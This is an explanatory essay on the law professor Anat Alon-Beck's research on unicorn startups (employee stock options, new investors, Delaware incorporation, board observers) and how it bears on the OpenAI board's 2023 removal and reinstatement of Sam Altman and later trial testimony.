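# Anat Alon-Beck on unicorn governance and the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

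## Alon-Beck's career and her research on unicorns

Anat Alon-Beck is a corporate law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. She studies unicorns, which are privately held, venture-backed startups valued at $1 billion or more. Her field became relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. OpenAI was by then a very large private company with Microsoft as its main investor and employees who held equity, yet a nonprofit's board controlled it. Alon-Beck had spent the preceding years studying companies with a more ordinary structure, and that work is the background to her later writing on AI companies.

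Alon-Beck earned her first law degree at Tel Aviv University in 2004, then an LLM in 2006 and a JSD, the research doctorate in law, in 2015, both at Cornell Law School. Her curriculum vitae lists Lynn Stout on her doctoral committee. Alon-Beck dedicated her first article on unicorns to Stout, a prominent critic of the idea that companies exist to maximise shareholder value. She taught at Dickinson College in Pennsylvania until 2017, held a fellowship in law and business at New York University until 2019, and then joined Case Western Reserve University as an assistant professor. The university's faculty page, *Anat Alon-Beck*, now lists her as Professor of Law.

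### Who controls a venture-backed startup

A startup of this kind usually has two classes of stock. Founders, employees and early individual backers hold common stock, while venture capital funds buy preferred stock. According to Alon-Beck's *Unicorn Stock Options* (2019), funds in the first large round typically take 40 to 60 percent of the company and ask it to reserve another 10 to 20 percent for employees. Preferred stock is so called because its holders are paid first. When a startup closes or is sold, the funds collect a fixed sum, the liquidation preference, and the common shareholders divide whatever is left. If the sale price is high enough that a percentage of the whole is worth more to the funds than the fixed sum, they convert their preferred stock into common at a rate agreed in advance.

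The funds usually get some control in return for their money. They negotiate for seats on the board of directors, often a majority, and for a vote on new fundraising and on any sale of the company. A board they control can fire the founders. All directors, whoever chose them, owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. The funds must repay their own investors, so they look for an exit, a way to turn shares into cash. The more common exit is a sale to another company. The other, which employees hope for, is an initial public offering (IPO), in which the company lists its shares on a stock exchange and anyone may buy them.

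This arrangement was based on an exit about four years after founding, but by 2019 the average was about eleven. Founders of the most sought-after companies had also learned to keep control while they waited. They gave themselves common stock with ten or twenty votes a share and employees stock with one, so most financings and sales needed the founders' consent. Snapchat even issued several series of preferred stock with no votes. Alon-Beck notes that founders have to win such terms again in each round. The practice was also less common than one might think from the famous cases. Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried, whose work she cites, found two classes of shares in only 15 percent of the venture-backed companies that went public between 2010 and 2012.

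### What happens to employees when the company stays private

An employee stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the strike price. Options vest over time, usually a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly over the next three. An employee who stays has up to ten years to exercise them by paying the strike price for the shares, but one who leaves typically has ninety days. People in Silicon Valley call this arrangement golden handcuffs. It matters more in California than elsewhere because the state does not generally enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

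A hypothetical employee resigns holding 10,000 vested options with a strike price of $2, when the company values its shares at $50. Exercising the options costs her 10,000 × $2 = $20,000. Her gain on paper is 10,000 × ($50 − $2) = $480,000, and for the ordinary type of option the tax authorities treat that gain as income immediately, even if no one will buy the shares. At an assumed tax rate of 40 percent, she owes $192,000. She therefore needs $212,000 in total, and must sell the shares for at least $21.20 each to break even. If the company is later sold and common stock receives $5 a share, she gets $50,000. Before any tax relief for the loss, she is then $162,000 poorer than if she had let the options lapse.

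The holder of a second type, the incentive stock option, normally pays no income tax until she sells the shares. But she may still owe tax on the paper gain under the alternative minimum tax, a parallel federal calculation. The option also loses its favourable tax status if she exercises it more than ninety days after leaving the company.

Alon-Beck's article discusses the real case of Good Technology, a unicorn that filed for an IPO in 2014 and then postponed it. In March 2015 its board turned down an $825 million offer because it still hoped to go public. Six months later, short of money, it sold the company for $425 million. The preferred shareholders recovered their investment, but employees learned that their common stock, worth $4.32 a share a year earlier, was worth 44 cents. Some had borrowed to pay the tax on exercising their options. Others had bought extra shares on a private resale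 market because they trusted the board's talk of an IPO and didn't know the company was in distress.

The Good Technology case is strong evidence that employees can misjudge their equity. Alon-Beck's wider claim is that employees had come to realize this, and that unicorns were having to renegotiate pay as a result. She cites Uber, which gave its software engineers equity worth an average of $157,000 a year, against $59,000 at Google, yet kept its employees for an average of only 1.2 years. The tenure figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because new arrivals lower the average at any company that is hiring fast, and Uber in those years also had a leadership crisis and lawsuits over sexual misconduct. She answers the second objection by citing Airbnb, where tenure averaged 1.64 years without comparable scandals. Changes in company policy are better evidence for her claim. Quora, Pinterest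 and Coinbase all gave departing employees longer to exercise their options, and Pinterest extended the period to seven years for those with two years' service.

Alon-Beck calls giving departing employees longer to exercise their options a flawed solution. Options that former employees still hold dilute current employees, and an employee with a ten-year window has a reason to collect options at one company, quit, and collect more at the next. She cites a model in which extending the window from ninety days to ten years dilutes current employees by 80 percent. The model comes from a post by Scott Kupor, managing partner of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who is not a neutral source. Whether the longer window transfers wealth from current to former employees also depends on the starting point. Someone who has worked four years for vested options may reasonably think she already owns them,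 and on that view the short window transfers wealth from employees who leave to those who stay.

Alon-Beck finds a defect in each of the other contractual remedies. Restricted stock units, which promise shares with no strike price, spare employees the cost of buying shares, but employees still cannot sell them. Snapchat's vesting schedule, which released 10 percent of a grant in the first year and 40 percent in the fourth, exposes the company to lawsuits from people dismissed just before the large final instalment. Company-approved sales help only the people the company allows to take part. When the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank bought Uber shares in December 2017, sellers needed at least 10,000 shares and had to meet a wealth test, and current employees could sell only half their holding.

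Her own proposals are therefore aimed at the law. Congress had already tried once: section 83(i) of the tax code, enacted in 2017, lets some employees defer the tax on exercise for up to five years. The company must offer equity to 80 percent of its staff to qualify, though, and the tax falls due after five years even if the shares have meanwhile collapsed. Alon-Beck wants Congress to rewrite the section. She also wants employees to receive, before they decide whether to exercise, much of what a professional investor would demand:

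- how much the company has raised, how much it owes, and who holds liquidation preferences or super-voting stock;
- a quarterly estimate of what the shares are worth;
- an independent audit, once the equity it grants to unsophisticated employees passes a set value.

The heaviest duties would fall only on companies with perhaps $200 million or more of equity outstanding. She would also go back to counting employees towards the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. This was a step towards the broader case she later made for disclosure by large private companies. These changes would not create a buyer for the shares, but with them Good Technology's employees would have known not to buy more.

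### New investors and the power of founders

Companies could delay an IPO because other investors were willing to supply the money. In *Alternative Venture Capital*, Alon-Beck (2020) uses the title term for these new investors: mutual funds, hedge funds, private equity firms, the investment arms of large corporations, sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, and SoftBank, which she treats separately. Figures from Sergey Chernenko, Josh Lerner and Yao Zeng, which she had used in 2019, show that fewer than 10 mutual funds invested directly in unicorns in 2010 and more than 140 did in 2016. Their holdings rose from under $1 billion to over $8 billion over the same period.

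These investors bargain for different things than a venture fund does. Alon-Beck singles out redemption rights, which let an investor make the company buy its shares back, and anti-dilution provisions, which compensate an investor if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Redemption rights are particularly useful to mutual funds, because their customers can withdraw money at any time and a fund full of shares it can't sell is in trouble when markets fall. But startups are also least able to pay then. In 2019 she warned that a wave of redemptions could force a unicorn to raise money on bad terms or drive it into bankruptcy. This is plausible, although she names no unicorn that failed this way.

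Research by Ronald Masulis and Rajarishi Nahata, which Alon-Beck cites, found that corporate investors held fewer board seats than venture funds when leading a round. The two economists interpreted this as founders keeping a potential rival at a distance.

Startups used to compete for a small pool of venture money, so the funds could ask for control in return. Alon-Beck argues that once several kinds of rich investor were competing to invest, founders could choose the money that came with the fewest conditions. The new investors could also buy out impatient early backers, which removed one of the main pressures for an IPO. Founders wanted to stay in charge and out of public view, and the new investors wanted their stake before the public could buy, so neither group had much reason to hurry toward an IPO.

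She opens the article with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised huge sums from wealthy and institutional investors and had two former secretaries of state on her board before the SEC charged her with massive fraud. She uses the case to argue against two changes made in 2020: the SEC widened the class of people who may invest in private companies, and the Department of Labor told retirement plans that they could include private equity. She says ordinary savers cannot negotiate redemption or anti-dilution rights. That is true, but Theranos makes the problem look worse than her argument requires, because Holmes deceived even investors who could negotiate such rights.

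Companies may also delay going public for reasons other than their founders' wish for control. *Why Do Startups Become Unicorns Instead of Going Public* (2024), which draws on a database of 639 US startups that became unicorns by late 2021, proposes that waiting is often efficient. A young company that depends on organization capital, roughly the know-how and routines it builds up internally, can damage it by going public too early. If so, employees' shares may also gain from the delay. One of the more drastic ideas in *Unicorn Stock Options* is that unicorns might have to publish the same financial information as listed companies, partly to nudge them towards an IPO. This would do little harm if founders are only protecting their position, but if waiting is efficient, some companies would list before they were ready and their employees would share the loss.

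### Whom an investor's director serves

In 2019 Alon-Beck remarked that founders' extra votes could interfere with a board's fiduciary duties, but she did not pursue the question. She returned to conflicts among shareholders in "Dual Fiduciaries, Corporate Law and Unicorns", which her curriculum vitae lists as a chapter in a 2023 collection edited by Christopher Bruner and Marc Moore. A common example of a dual fiduciary is a venture fund partner who sits on a startup's board. She owes loyalty to the fund's investors and, as a director, to the startup. When she acts as a director, her duty to the startup governs, so she may not run the company for the fund's benefit even if the fund chose her for the board.

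That is hard to apply because the holders of the two classes of stock can have opposite interests. Suppose, in another invented case, that a fund owns half of a company and has a liquidation preference of $60 million. A buyer offers $60 million today. If the board refuses, there is an even chance that the company will later sell for $140 million and an even chance that it will be worth nothing. Waiting is worth $70 million on average, so it is better for the company as a whole. The fund does better if the company sells now, because it collects the full $60 million, while waiting gives it an even chance of $70 million, which is worth $35 million. The common shareholders get nothing from the sale and an expected $35 million from waiting.

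Delaware's Court of Chancery, the most important business court in the United States, decided a similar dispute in *In re Trados* (2013), which Alon-Beck cites in her article on stock options. The board of a software company had sold it for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders took the rest, and the common shareholders got nothing. The court held that when the two groups' interests diverge, directors should generally favour the common shareholders, because they own whatever remains after contractual claims are met, while preferred shareholders must rely on their contract for their special rights. It found that the directors had not dealt fairly with the common shareholders, but still ruled for the directors because it concluded that the common stock had been worthless before the sale.

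Even a director who accepts that rule may not know what to do in a unicorn, where the common shareholders no longer have the same interests. A founder with ten votes a share, a salary and perhaps some cash from an earlier stock sale can afford to wait for an IPO, but an engineer with a tax loan cannot. At Good Technology, the refusal to sell ruined the common shareholders. An investor that does not want a director's duties can ask for a board observer's seat, which has no vote. Observer seats later became central to Alon-Beck's writing on OpenAI.

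### Why the law of one state matters

In the United States, a company may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs the relations between its directors and shareholders. Scholars had long assumed that most private companies incorporate in their home state. In *Incorporating Unicorns*, Alon-Beck (2024) tested this assumption on the largest private companies. She took 220 US unicorns from a tracker run by PitchBook, a financial data company, and used state registers to find where each was incorporated. The tracker covered companies that became unicorns from 2016 on, and she collected data up to 2021. Delaware had 215 of the companies, or just under 98 percent, which she reports as 97. California and New York had two each, and Maryland had one.

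| Type of company | Share incorporated in Delaware |
|---|---|
| Unicorns in her sample | 97% |
| US companies that went public in 2022 | about 79% |
| Fortune 500 companies | 68.2% |
| Early-stage venture-backed startups, first funded 2000–2002 | about 67% |
| Small private companies, 2005–2007 | about 2% |

The comparison groups come from different years and different researchers, so the exact gaps mean little, but no plausible correction would make unicorns look like small private firms. Her explanation of the pattern is less well supported. She points to the model charter that the National Venture Capital Association published in 2003, to investors from other states, and to founders and lawyers who have used Delaware before. All of these probably play a part, but her study only counts and describes the companies, and only five of the 220 are outside Delaware, which leaves almost no basis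 for comparison.

Alon-Beck takes the figure as evidence that states compete by writing better law for shareholders, since experienced investors would not choose a state that favoured managers. By the end of the article she softens this claim, describing Delaware as friendly to management but still protective of shareholders. The softer version is safer because the choice of Delaware reflects what suits founders, funds and their lawyers, and employees had no say in it. She is well aware of this, and urges Delaware's courts to stop companies from requiring employees to give up their right to inspect the books in order to receive options.

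Her confidence in Delaware also has limits. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, Ken Moelis. Within six months the state legislature changed the law to permit such agreements. She expects the change to strengthen founders and majority owners, and thinks minority shareholders may start to look at other states. There is little sign of a departure so far. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), the compiler of a new set of state incorporation records that took six years to build reported conclusions similar to hers about Delaware's hold on incorporations.

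Alon-Beck's companion article, *Delaware Beware* (2024), introduces the term "long-term private giant" for companies that may never go public. Her examples in *Incorporating Unicorns* are Elon Musk's companies, including the AI company xAI. Most unicorns do not yet fit the description. She cites a study by the Stanford economist Ilya Strebulaev in which 601 of 1,110 unicorns had exited by March 2023, 311 of them through a conventional IPO.

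## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and her reading of it

By November 2023 OpenAI had much in common with the companies Alon-Beck studies, but its investors had no say in who sat on its board.

### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed far more money, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation, an arrangement called nonprofit control. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors could not vote directors out.

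The subsidiary was a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money and the nonprofit received anything above that. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, investors including Microsoft agreed to caps of up to 100 times their investment. The 100-fold cap applied to the first investors. One who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would take the other $500 million. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful, and short of that its investors wanted the same thing as investors in any startup.

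The directors' obligations were more unusual than the cap. OpenAI declared in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and nonprofit directors legally owe their duties to the organization's charitable purposes. A partnership agreement for one of the subsidiaries put those purposes ahead of profits for the other participants. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Microsoft had nevertheless invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. Much of that investment was probably credits for Microsoft's cloud computing, which OpenAI could not work without.

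### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, the board's chair. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote. The announcement, which the forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* reproduces, gave as the reason that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but offered no example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

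Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring both men back. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Nadella had already promised Altman a job and said anyone else leaving OpenAI was welcome at Microsoft. Sutskever joined the calls for Altman's return.

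The directors gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The departing directors won an independent investigation and an assurance that Altman would not rejoin the board, but he was back on it by March 2024.

### What later testimony changed

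Early reports suggested a quarrel over safety, with Sutskever thinking Altman was bringing products to market too fast. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the investigation instead attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Much of the detail came out later, when Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit's mission and the case went to trial in 2026.

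Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of her accounts with the people involved.

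In one of those accounts, the memo alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. Trust and safety are harder to separate than the investigation's finding implies, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information about safety cannot oversee safety if it doubts his word. On this incident, though, the directors relied on second-hand evidence.

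Murati's testimony supports parts of both sides' case. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she had also wanted him back. In The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) quote her saying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also confirmed that after the firing the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival AI company, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The jury did not settle these disputes, because it rejected Musk's claims as filed too late without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

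### What Alon-Beck said at the time

Alon-Beck commented within days in the Financial Times' *Share sale set to test financial impact of OpenAI's leadership turmoil*. Before the firing, OpenAI's employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. She said the episode had "hurt their valuation" and was "just a mess", and she did not expect the valuation to rise unless OpenAI took "the proper measures", which she did not specify. She said it was "not good" that D'Angelo stayed on the board, meaning that OpenAI should have replaced all four directors who dismissed Altman. She also discussed the episode in a Yahoo Finance article, "Lessons from the corporate governance 'mess' at OpenAI", which Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck examines OpenAI drama* (2023) lists.

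She was right about the immediate damage. In *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor cite three former employees who by Saturday expected either no sale or a lower price. But the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned, and it closed in February 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of a year earlier. Her forecast is harder to judge because it came with a condition, and OpenAI did replace most of its board.

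Her objection to D'Angelo makes sense if the board first needed to regain the confidence of investors and staff. But replacing the whole board would have left no director who had heard the case against Altman, just as the company was about to investigate it.

### OpenAI beside an ordinary unicorn

In these remarks Alon-Beck did not apply her research on unicorns to the ouster. Founders and investors share control of the board in the usual unicorn, but neither group controlled OpenAI's. Her account of founders choosing the money with the fewest conditions helps explain why Microsoft and the venture funds accepted so little control. But she expected the power that investors gave up to go to founders, and at OpenAI it went to the nonprofit. Altman had no super-voting shares to protect him, and the board could dismiss him without anyone else's approval.

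Altman still proved very hard to remove. Microsoft could not vote, but it could hire OpenAI's staff and it supplied its computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Investor rights like those Alon-Beck discusses, including redemption and board seats, matter less when the investor is also a supplier the company cannot replace.

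The employees differ from those in her research too. OpenAI's staff, like Good Technology's, had few chances to sell their shares, but a sale was weeks away. An employee whose equity was worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation could expect it to be worth almost $3 million at $86 billion, ignoring dilution. Meanwhile, some outside investors were considering marking their OpenAI equity down to zero. Golden handcuffs are much weaker when nearly everyone threatens to leave together than when one person leaves and the shares keep their value, because a mass departure would leave even those who stay with shares worth little. Microsoft's offer also removed most of the risk of unemployment.

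The employees may have signed mainly for reasons other than money. The board had told them almost nothing about why it removed Altman, and many were loyal to him. Sutskever, who held a large stake, testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

The largest difference is in the directors' duties. Even a dual fiduciary serves investors who all want the shares to be worth more, and can follow the rule in *Trados* when those investors disagree. OpenAI's directors had no group of shareholders to favour, since their duty was to the charity's purpose. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director of an ordinary unicorn could hardly defend that position.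 Sutskever thought it could be right in some extreme case but was "definitely" wrong in November 2023.

### OpenAI as a charity

Toner's answer is easier to understand if OpenAI is seen first as a charity, as the tax and nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz see it. In their view, nonprofit control helped OpenAI keep its tax exemption while its subsidiaries sold equity, so it was more than an odd term that investors had to tolerate. Fortune (2024) reported that some specialists thought OpenAI had reached or passed the limits of that structure within a year of the firing.

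Treating OpenAI as a charity also changes how one judges the firing. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's case that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important tasks, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He also said a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of events, but a board's power to dismiss its chief executive did not depend on that version.

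The former directors have defended themselves on similar grounds. One of them said the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". McCauley testified that the structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and had come to think that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another former director, also testified that the board was alarmed to get no notice of the release. She is close to Musk, but her account matches Toner's on this point. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner also accused one of the company's lawyers of using an "intimidation" tactic.

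This defence makes a strong case that the directors had the authority to act, but a weaker one that they acted with care. They had a reason to keep the plan from Altman, but much less reason to leave 750 employees without an explanation after they removed him, or to rely so heavily on one executive's screenshots.

Charity law gave the directors little practical help that week either. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties, so the intended beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, cannot. Outsiders also have little information. Aprill told Stokel-Walker in 2026 that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little, and Alon-Beck makes a similar complaint about unicorns.

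### The "Amoral Drift" reading

The Harvard Law Review chapter focuses more on why the board lost. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for listed companies that gradually give up their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits, for example by polluting more. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate such bids and pollute more before any bidder appears.

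OpenAI had no dispersed public shareholders, and its founders had protected the board against investors' votes. The chapter argues that the threat came instead from employees and Microsoft. It calls them "superstakeholders" because they had a large interest in future profits and also supplied labour and computing power that the company needed to operate. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can sell or sue, but these groups could stop the company from functioning.

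The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. Evidence from the trial has since given the argument some support, including Murati's fear of collapse and Zilis's recollection of Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. The finding that the firing was about trust does not undermine the argument, which depends only on who could reverse the decision. The case for a drift towards profit is less certain, because employees who wanted a competent process, or simply wanted Altman back, would have defeated the board just as effectively as employees who wanted to be rich. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and similarly concludes that structures meant to balance commerce with a public mission do not withstand financial pressure.

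One of the chapter's remedies is to grant employees shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over about three years. A board that has drifted from the company's mission would be a poor judge of safety, so the chapter favors an outside evaluator. Three years is also short if the worst harms appear much later. Another remedy is to borrow instead of issuing equity, using debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash, although few investors would want to buy such debt.

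Alon-Beck's proposals in *Unicorn Stock Options* address the opposite concern, that equity exposes employees to too much risk. Her disclosure rules would have given OpenAI's staff more information but would not have changed their financial interest in Altman's return.

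## Board observers: Microsoft's seat at OpenAI and a proposal to guard missions

After the crisis, Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board. A board observer has a contractual right to attend board meetings and receive board papers. Alon-Beck was studying such seats at the time with Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College in New York and the University of Haifa. Much of what Alon-Beck has published about OpenAI comes from their joint work.

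### What observers do and why investors want them

An observer can ask questions and offer advice, but only the directors decide. Delaware's courts generally give directors unrestricted access to a company's information, while observers see only what their contract grants, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Board Observer* (2025). Companies have reason to withhold some information from observers, because a company may lose its right to keep legal advice confidential in court if an observer is present when lawyers advise the board.

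In *Board Observers* (2025), Packin and Alon-Beck call the arrangement "control without formal control". An investor can monitor its investment and press its views without taking on a director's legal duties. For a venture fund, this avoids the dual-fiduciary problem, because a partner who is only an observer can openly argue for the fund's interests. She owes no duty to the startup's other shareholders, so they gain nothing from this.

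Regulation also makes observer seats appealing. Antitrust law restricts who may sit on the boards of competing companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and an observer seat gives a foreign investor no formal control. Firms that manage pension money also want to limit their liability under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. But observers can still pass on private information, and Packin and Alon-Beck acknowledge in *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that CFIUS has tried to stop foreign investors from using observer seats this way for that reason.

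The court ruling that *The Board Whisperers* cites most in favour of observers is fairly narrow. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), investors tried to hold a non-voting observer liable over a stock offering document under the Securities Act, which covers directors and people who perform similar functions. A federal appeals court refused because the document described no director-like powers for the observer. Packin and Alon-Beck point out that the case was about securities law. It did not settle whether an observer who dominates a board owes fiduciary duties, or whether a company can lawfully hold an observer seat at a competitor.

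To find out how common observers are, the two authors added questions to a National Venture Capital Association survey in the last quarter of 2023. Chief financial officers of 147 US venture funds responded. At 82 percent of the funds, at least one portfolio company had a board observer, and this was true of every fund managing more than $500 million. Because one observer is enough for a fund to be counted, large funds would score higher even if they were no more interested in observers. If every investment had a 10 percent chance of including an observer's seat, a fund with five companies would have a 41 percent chance of holding at least one, and a fund with forty would have a chance of over 98 percent. The survey is good evidence that investors regard the seat as a normal term, but it doesn't show how many startups have an observer.

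### Microsoft's seven months in the room

Altman announced Microsoft's seat on 29 November 2023, about a week after his return. The abstract of *Board Observers* places the seat during his removal, but Microsoft had no observer when the directors dismissed him. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the observer could see confidential information, and investors were unlikely to get a vote on the nonprofit's board. Nairametrics names the observer as Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive. An earlier seat would probably not have given Microsoft more than the one minute's notice it got, because the four directors kept their plan even from Brockman, the board's chair, and were unlikely to discuss it in front of Microsoft.

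In May 2024 Packin and Alon-Beck presented the seat as a prime example of what observers are for. They wrote that it had given Microsoft insight into OpenAI's governance without breaking antitrust law, as a directorship might have. But they also saw a problem, because Microsoft had since hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Inflection, and his team. An observer could now pass what she heard at OpenAI to an employer with a rival group of researchers. Packin and Alon-Beck called for firmer rules on observers but did not say what the rules should be.

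Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. In a letter to OpenAI quoted by Fortune (2024), Microsoft said that the new board had made "significant progress" and that the role was no longer necessary. Packin and Alon-Beck attribute the departure to regulatory scrutiny, which is plausible because officials in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining such partnerships. OpenAI, which still depended on Microsoft's computers, said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

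Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, an arrangement lawyers call an interlock. The danger is that rivals that share a director can learn each other's plans and stop competing in earnest. According to BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies*, the ban applied in 2025 when each company had more than $51.38 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, unless either one's competing sales were below $5.138 million. Many startups are large enough to meet those tests.

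Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether the ban covers observers. He complained about Templeton and about Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who had sat on both companies' boards. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in a court filing, *Statement of Interest of the United States*, that section 8 applies "regardless of form" and that nobody can escape it by sitting on a competitor's board as an observer. According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, the agencies also said that a claim could survive after someone leaves the seat if sensitive information had stayed with the other company.

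The statement was an argument to a judge, not a ruling, and the agencies said only that observers count as directors "in certain circumstances". BCLP's lawyers read it as a request to widen the ban. The statement came in the last days of the Biden administration, but Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* notes that the FTC was unanimous and calls a reversal unlikely. Ten months later, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still treated it as a warning to companies.

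The agencies' concern about information passing between competitors weakens what Packin and Alon-Beck wrote in May 2024. They had relied on Microsoft's observer having no vote, but the seat's main benefit to Microsoft was information. They had come close to the same objection themselves in their remark about Inflection. By 2026 they were citing the agencies' statement and telling companies to keep competitive information away from observers.

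### An observer for the mission

Templeton was Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board. In *The Impact Observer*, Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) propose a similar observer to protect a company's mission. Their proposal is for companies with both investors and a social purpose, including public benefit corporations (PBCs). A Delaware PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under section 365 of the state's corporation law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit named in the company's charter, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since its restructuring in October 2025.

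The balancing duty is very hard to enforce. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Delaware's legislators did not say how much weight each interest should get, so directors could give profit a third of the weight or a fifth. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Even directors who fail that test usually owe no damages. Only shareholders can sue, not the people the mission is supposed to benefit, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026, that was about $7.6 billion of stock. Packin and Alon-Beck add that shareholders rarely bring such cases even where the law gives them a special procedure.

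OpenAI's charter is stricter than the statute because its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter trace this provision to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The directors still decide what the mission requires.

An impact observer would receive the same papers as the directors, attend their meetings, and warn them of mission drift, the gradual departure from a company's stated purpose under commercial pressure. Packin and Alon-Beck prefer an observer to another director mainly because of liability. Under *Caremark*, a Delaware decision from 1996, directors can be liable for a sustained failure to monitor the company, and courts may expect more of a director with specialist knowledge. They argue that an observer, who doesn't face that liability, can ask awkward questions more freely. But directors can also be liable under *Caremark*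 for ignoring warning signs, which gives them a reason to speak up. Directors of public benefit corporations also already face almost no liability over the mission. The observer's independence from the chief executive and from re-election seems a better reason to expect candour.

The contract would limit the observer to listening and advising. The company would withhold forward-looking competitive information and protect its legal advice with confidentiality agreements and separate committee sessions. It would also publish who the observer is, who appointed them, and what information they may receive.

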